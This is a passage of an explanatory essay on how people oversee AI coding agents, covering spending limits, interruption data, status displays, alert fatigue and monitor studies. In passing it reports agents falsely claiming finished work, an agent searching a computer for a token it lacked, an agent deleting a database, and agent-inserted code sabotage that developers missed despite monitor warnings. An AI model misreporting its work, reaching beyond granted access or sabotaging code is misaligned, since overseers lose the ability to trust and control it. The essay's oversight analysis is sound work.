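Tests are also less conclusive for an agent. The SEC thinks retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed the disabled counter. A conventional program that fails such a test will normally fail it again under the same conditions, but an agent might pass the same test nine times and fail the tenth.

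Of the controls Knight lacked, pre-set financial limits are the hardest to apply to an AI agent. Every share order has a dollar value, so a broker can add up its exposure before sending each one. A harness can do the same with payments and model charges, but the request that deleted PocketOS's database had no dollar value to count toward a limit.

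## What operators see and when they step in: Codex and Claude Code

Whoever pays for an agent's model calls can cap the spending. Reed Albergotti, technology editor at the news site Semafor, had never set a cap. In *AI makes mistakes, too* (2026), he describes finding at the start of July, after two weeks in Europe, that OpenAI kept charging him $5, on some days more than 20 times.

The money went to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. About a month earlier, a glitch had erased his Codex chats. He reinstalled the app and asked Codex to revive an ambitious project, but the agent got stuck in a loop, reviewing the same data. It was running on a Mac Mini that he used remotely, and he wasn't checking it because he was abroad with a poor connection. Automatic top-ups kept adding credits. The bill came to just under $500, in nearly 100 charges of $5, and OpenAI gave no refund.

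He could have seen the agent repeating itself on the Mac Mini, credits draining from his OpenAI account, and charges piling up, but he had to go and look for each of these signals. A single $5 charge also looks harmless. According to an OpenAI help page, usage draws on credits only after the customer has used up the plan's included allowance, so the agent had probably been looping for a while before it cost him anything extra.

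A charge also doesn't show which run caused it. In a forum post titled *Codex credits are draining while idle / not actively used*, one user complained that they couldn't find a clear breakdown of credits by task or session.

*Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)* describes a monthly limit on automatic purchases. A $50 limit would have stopped the purchases after the tenth, about half a day into the worst stretch, and the agent would probably have stopped once the credits ran out. A budget for the run would have been better, because a monthly limit also blocks useful work for the rest of the month.

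A spending limit has to cover the account that pays. In *Enabling auto-reload on an API key has silently enabled uncapped auto-reload*, another user reported capping purchases for an API key (a password for programs) at $30 a month and paying $192.24 in two days. The user then found automatic purchases switched on, without a cap, in the settings of a linked ChatGPT account, and suspected that one setting had activated the other. The post alone doesn't establish that.

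### How long agents run and how often people interrupt them

Albergotti's story is one case, whereas for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with its models. It could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent, but could see only single tool calls in other companies' software. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the data themselves, so they had Claude classify it.

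Anthropic's "turn" is closer to what earlier sections call a run. It starts when Claude begins working and ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median run in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The threshold for the longest 0.1 per cent rose from about 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, before falling somewhat. Somebody who starts 50 runs a day would see one that long about every 20 days, and so would get little practice at supervising long runs.

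| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude acts without asking for any approval | About 20 per cent (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40 per cent (by 750 sessions) |
| Runs that the user interrupts | 5 per cent (around 10 sessions) | About 9 per cent |

Claude also stopped by itself. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of cases). In 12 per cent of cases it stopped to ask for a missing credential or other access, as Crane's agent should have done instead of searching the computer for a token.

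These questions are useful, but they depend on the model recognizing its own uncertainty. Anthropic warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments. Albergotti doesn't mention his agent asking any questions.

### What an interruption rate can show

Anthropic thinks that experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. The data fit that reading, and they show at least that some people watch active runs and use the stop control.

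Interruption rates don't show whether people stop the right runs. Suppose a user interrupts 9 runs out of 100. If 10 runs needed interrupting and the user caught 9 of them, the supervision was excellent. If 40 needed it, the user missed at least 31, and the interruption rate is still 9 per cent. To tell these cases apart, somebody would have to check a sample of the uninterrupted runs for faults. The rate also counts an interruption after five seconds the same as one after 40 minutes.

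The rise from 5 to 9 per cent could have other causes too. A user who approves each action can reject a bad one without interrupting anything, so switching to automatic approval should raise the interruption rate even if the user watches no more closely. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start.

Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats this fall as a good sign, though it also treats more frequent interruptions by customers as one. Both interpretations may be right, but if so, interpreting the intervention rate requires another measure, such as the success rate.

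Many interruptions also have little to do with containing damage. In Anthropic's sample, 32 per cent were to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17 per cent came because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7 per cent came because users had got enough help. Wu, Wermke and colleagues found a similar emphasis in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers. In that survey, 57 per cent said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The usual reason was that the agent had misunderstood the task or taken a wrong direction (65 per cent), while 34 per cent had stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

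### A status display, field by field

Anthropic recommends giving users trustworthy visibility into what agents are doing and a simple way to intervene. Suppose the mail server keeps timing out while the invoice agent is sending its twelve reminders. A useful display might show this:

| Field | What it shows | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| State | Running, possibly stuck: same call 6 times | The harness's record of tool calls |
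| Turns | 38 of 50 | The harness's counter |
| Money | $4.10 of $5.00, including helper runs | Tokens used, at the provider's prices |
| Current action | Emailing Harding about invoice 1043, for 20 seconds | The tool call |
| Last real progress | 14 minutes ago, reminder 7 of 12 | The mail server's confirmations |
| Helper runs | 1 active, 3 started in total | The harness |
| Stop | Ready | A recent check that the harness responds |
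| Updated | 2 seconds ago | The display's own clock |

The state needs at least three values: "running" when the agent is working, "waiting" when it can't continue until something else happens, and "stuck" when it probably won't get any further by itself. The "waiting" state should also show what the agent is waiting for, because the bookkeeper can answer a question but can't do much about a slow accounting system.

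According to OpenClaw, a session's own queue can be empty while its run is still waiting for a place in the shared lane, so a harness that displayed only the session's queue would wrongly show that nothing was waiting.

Turn counts and spending are hard to interpret without their limits, and a comparison with a normal day also helps. "$5 charged" wouldn't alarm anybody, but "$100 today, usually $2" might have prompted Albergotti to check his Mac Mini.

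The display should show the current action's target and effect, not just the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, attributes 31 partly to approval prompts that didn't show the user what would happen. One example is "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever is in the script. When the harness can't work out the effect in advance, the display should show "effect unknown".

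Helper runs should appear on the same screen as the run that started them. The screen should show both how many are active and how many have been started in total, since a run with only five helpers active at a time can still start hundreds. The stop control should also stop the helpers, work from a phone, and change to "stopped" only when the work has ended. The last field is there because operators could mistake a frozen display for a quiet agent.

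### Signs of life and signs of progress

A spinner, a typing indicator and a rising token count all show that a program is running. Albergotti's agent would have shown any such sign on every day of its loop. Engineers often have a program send a regular signal, called a heartbeat, to show that it hasn't crashed, but a program can keep sending heartbeats while it repeats the same useless step.

One remedy is to make the heartbeat conditional. OpenClaw keeps renewing a heartbeat for an incoming message while the message waits its turn. If preparing the run fails repeatedly, OpenClaw stops renewing the heartbeat, and a separate timer can then retry the message or set it aside.

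A measure of progress should change only when the task advances. For the invoice agent, this is the number of reminders the mail server has accepted. For a coding agent, it could be the number of required tests that pass. In Albergotti's project, the harness could have counted each record only the first time the agent reviewed it. That count would have stopped rising while the token count kept rising.

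Someone has to choose a progress measure before the run starts, and some tasks don't have a good one. For example, an agent exploring an idea may read for half an hour before it produces anything. The display should then show that there is no progress measure, and the operator has to rely on limits. Even a good measure can mislead, since reminders sent by mistake also count as progress.

The agent's own summary is an unreliable measure of progress. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41 per cent of developers said agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. Lemkin's agent also made false reports to him. Agents' explanations after the fact are weak evidence too, as in Yue's and Crane's cases. Codex told Albergotti that the agent had taken his prompt "too literally", although Codex had written the prompt.

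*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard for people who run several coding agents at once. Each agent has a card showing its state, the files it has touched and a one-line description that a second model writes from the logs. The description is quicker to read than the logs and doesn't rely on the agent to judge itself, but the second model can misread what happened. The number of files touched can come straight from the harness, so a display should show it separately from the model's description.

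### How delay turns into harm

Once an agent starts doing damage, the total depends on how fast it works and how long it continues. If r is the number of harmful actions per unit of time, then

$$H \approx r \times (t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{stop}})$$

Suppose an agent deletes two files a second. The operator takes 60 seconds to notice, 10 seconds to decide that this is wrong and 30 seconds to find the stop control and make it work. By then, 100 seconds have passed and the agent has deleted 200 files. The table shows what different changes would do.

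| Change | Notice | Decide | Stop | Files lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 s | 10 s | 30 s | 200 |
| An alert about the deletions | 5 s | 10 s | 30 s | 90 |
| A rule, agreed in advance, about when to stop | 60 s | 2 s | 30 s | 184 |
| A stop button next to the status display | 60 s | 10 s | 1 s | 142 |
| All three | 5 s | 2 s | 1 s | 16 |
| At most one deletion every 10 seconds | 60 s | 10 s | 30 s | 10 |
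| Automatic stop at 20 deletions | | | | 20 |

A status display mainly shortens the time to notice a problem, if somebody is watching it. It also shortens the time to decide if it names the current action clearly. A loop detector that only warns helps a person notice, while one that ends the run doesn't need a person to notice or decide. Turn limits and budgets also end the run without a person, but later. A reliable abort shortens the last delay. A concurrency guard shortens none of these delays, but it lowers r if several runs would otherwise be deleting files at once.

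Limiting the agent to one deletion every ten seconds works better than all three improvements to the operator's reactions, and it works even if the operator is inattentive. It also slows legitimate deletions, so clearing out 1,000 old files would take nearly three hours.

The relation also shows where effort is wasted. On his worst days, Albergotti was losing about $100 a day, or 7 cents a minute. Deciding nine minutes faster would have saved him about 60 cents, while noticing a day earlier would have saved about $100. The relation assumes a steady rate, so it doesn't fit a single destructive call, and it underestimates the harm if helper runs start more helpers. The time to stop also includes any time after the run ends when its effects continue.

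### Why people miss things

Operators take longest to notice a problem when they are away, and that delay is the hardest to shorten. For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers at work and had them draw diagrams of how they supervise agents. The developers distinguished monitoring an agent from simply waiting for it. One described doing other work while waiting, "or I just watch YouTube". That is reasonable with a well-limited agent, since people delegate tasks so they can do something else. Some people build their own alarms for these periods. A developer on Reddit described setting up monitors for agents that get "hung or stuck in place".

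An operator who stays at the screen still can't read everything that even a single coding agent writes. Long and colleagues cite measurements of 34 to 47 tokens per second for coding agents, while an adult reads about 5, so an agent writes six to nine times faster than a person can read.

People also overestimate how well they have checked. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with an agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the supplied tests didn't catch. The participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions, but they fixed just 28 of the 71 hidden mistakes. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

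A visible failure seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came right after one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Eleven cases are very few, and across the whole study people caught about 40 per cent of hidden mistakes whether these came before or after the visible failure. Still, the pattern fits older research on automation, which Dissanayake and colleagues cite, in which people monitor a system less the more reliably it works.

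In this study, programming skill helped participants catch hidden mistakes, but familiarity with agents made no measurable difference. Beginners caught 17 per cent of the mistakes and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though the groups had only six and seven people respectively. Anthropic's experienced users may therefore have learned to trust the agent without learning to catch its mistakes. However, the participants were checking finished code, which isn't quite the same as watching a run.

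Activity is a poor sign of attention in people, too. Participants who caught a mistake spent 62 per cent of their time not typing, compared with 43 per cent for those who missed it. Those who caught it may have been reading or thinking while they weren't typing.

### Approvals and alerts that people stop reading

People often answer approval prompts without looking, although the prompts should let them notice a problem before the agent acts. Among Wu and colleagues' respondents, 64 per cent often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review, as did 61 per cent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. The figure was 70 per cent among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, against 43 per cent among the others. People who use agents more may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the difference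 remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

These are the respondents' own estimates, and the sample isn't representative, but other evidence is consistent with them. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports of damaged files, and the users had accepted that risk to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Willison also thinks asking people to click "OK" every few steps clearly won't produce safe behaviour.

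Fewer prompts would help. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and 2 wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls from other companies' software, 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. If that share held and only such calls triggered prompts, an operator whose agents make 1,000 calls a day would see about eight prompts a day, which is few enough to read.

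Alerts lose their effect in the same way. Suppose an operator has 1,000 runs a month, of which 10 get stuck. A detector catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 990. About 50 of the resulting 59 alerts are false, so the operator may overlook a real one, as Knight's staff overlooked the 97 emails.

People can also ignore a correct warning. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94 per cent failed to spot sabotage that an agent had put in their code. When a monitor warned them, 56 per cent still accepted the sabotaged code, and some said they "didn't dwell on" the alerts. The warning helped, but it was not enough on its own to protect most developers.

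### Several runs at once

The developers that Long and colleagues interviewed usually ran three agents at once. They found it hardest to notice when an agent had asked a question or hit an error, and sometimes discovered much later that it had been waiting. Waiting does no damage, but an operator who misses a question can also miss a mistake.

If an operator checks five runs in rotation and spends a minute on each, a run can go wrong for four minutes before the operator returns to it. An agent deleting two files a second would delete 480 in that time. The operator can't shorten this gap much by checking faster, because each check would then show less.

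A good display helps operators notice when agents need attention. When 16 developers tested Long and colleagues' dashboard and planning tool, their agreement that they noticed when agents had finished or needed them rose from 3.6 without the tool to 6.2 with it, on a seven-point scale. They also completed 63 per cent more tasks per minute with the tool. But they felt hardly more in control (3.9 without it, 4.3 with it), and their ratings of whether their interventions had worked barely changed. Neither of these differences was statistically significant, though with 16 people and 20-minute tasks, the study could have missed a modest improvement.

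The same developers also ran more agents when they had the dashboard, 3.3 at peak instead of 2.3. That may be a good use of the time saved, but the extra agent takes up some of the attention gained. An operator who installs a better display and doubles the number of runs might notice problems no sooner than before.

### How common these controls are

A survey by Cognizant (2026), an IT services company, suggests that large companies often lack the controls that would have stopped Albergotti's agent. Only 32 per cent of the organizations surveyed had automatic breakers for loops and retries, the least common safeguard on Cognizant's list. About 46 per cent had defined when a person steps in for most of their workflows. Nearly all (97 per cent) reported an agent session that exceeded its expected cost or activity, and 36 per cent reported one that materially affected their budget or operations.

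Cognizant surveyed 250 managers responsible for technology spending, all at director level or above, in the United States, Britain and India. Their companies had revenues of at least $500 million. The survey ran from 27 August to 5 September. Cognizant published the results on 24 November with an advertisement for its own product for controlling AI costs, so it benefits if the problem looks large.

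The 97 per cent figure is close to meaningless, because it would include a run that was expected to cost $2 and cost $3. The 36 per cent figure is more informative. The figure for loop breakers may be too low, because finance managers don't necessarily know what the engineers have installed. The other 68 per cent may still have other limits, such as turn limits or budgets.

A widely repeated story about runaway costs deserves even more caution. In November 2025, two agents in a market-research system supposedly passed work back and forth for 11 days and ran up a $47,000 bill. PolicyLayer's *Runaway Tool Loops* traces the story to several posts that seem to share one original author, and PolicyLayer found no named company or conventional post-mortem. PolicyLayer sells software that limits tool calls, so it had no obvious reason to play the story down.

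The system had four agents, so the story isn't about a single agent. PolicyLayer also repeats weekly spending figures of $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400 before the final total, but four weeks don't fit in 11 days. Some of the figures may date from before the loop began, or somebody may have made them up.
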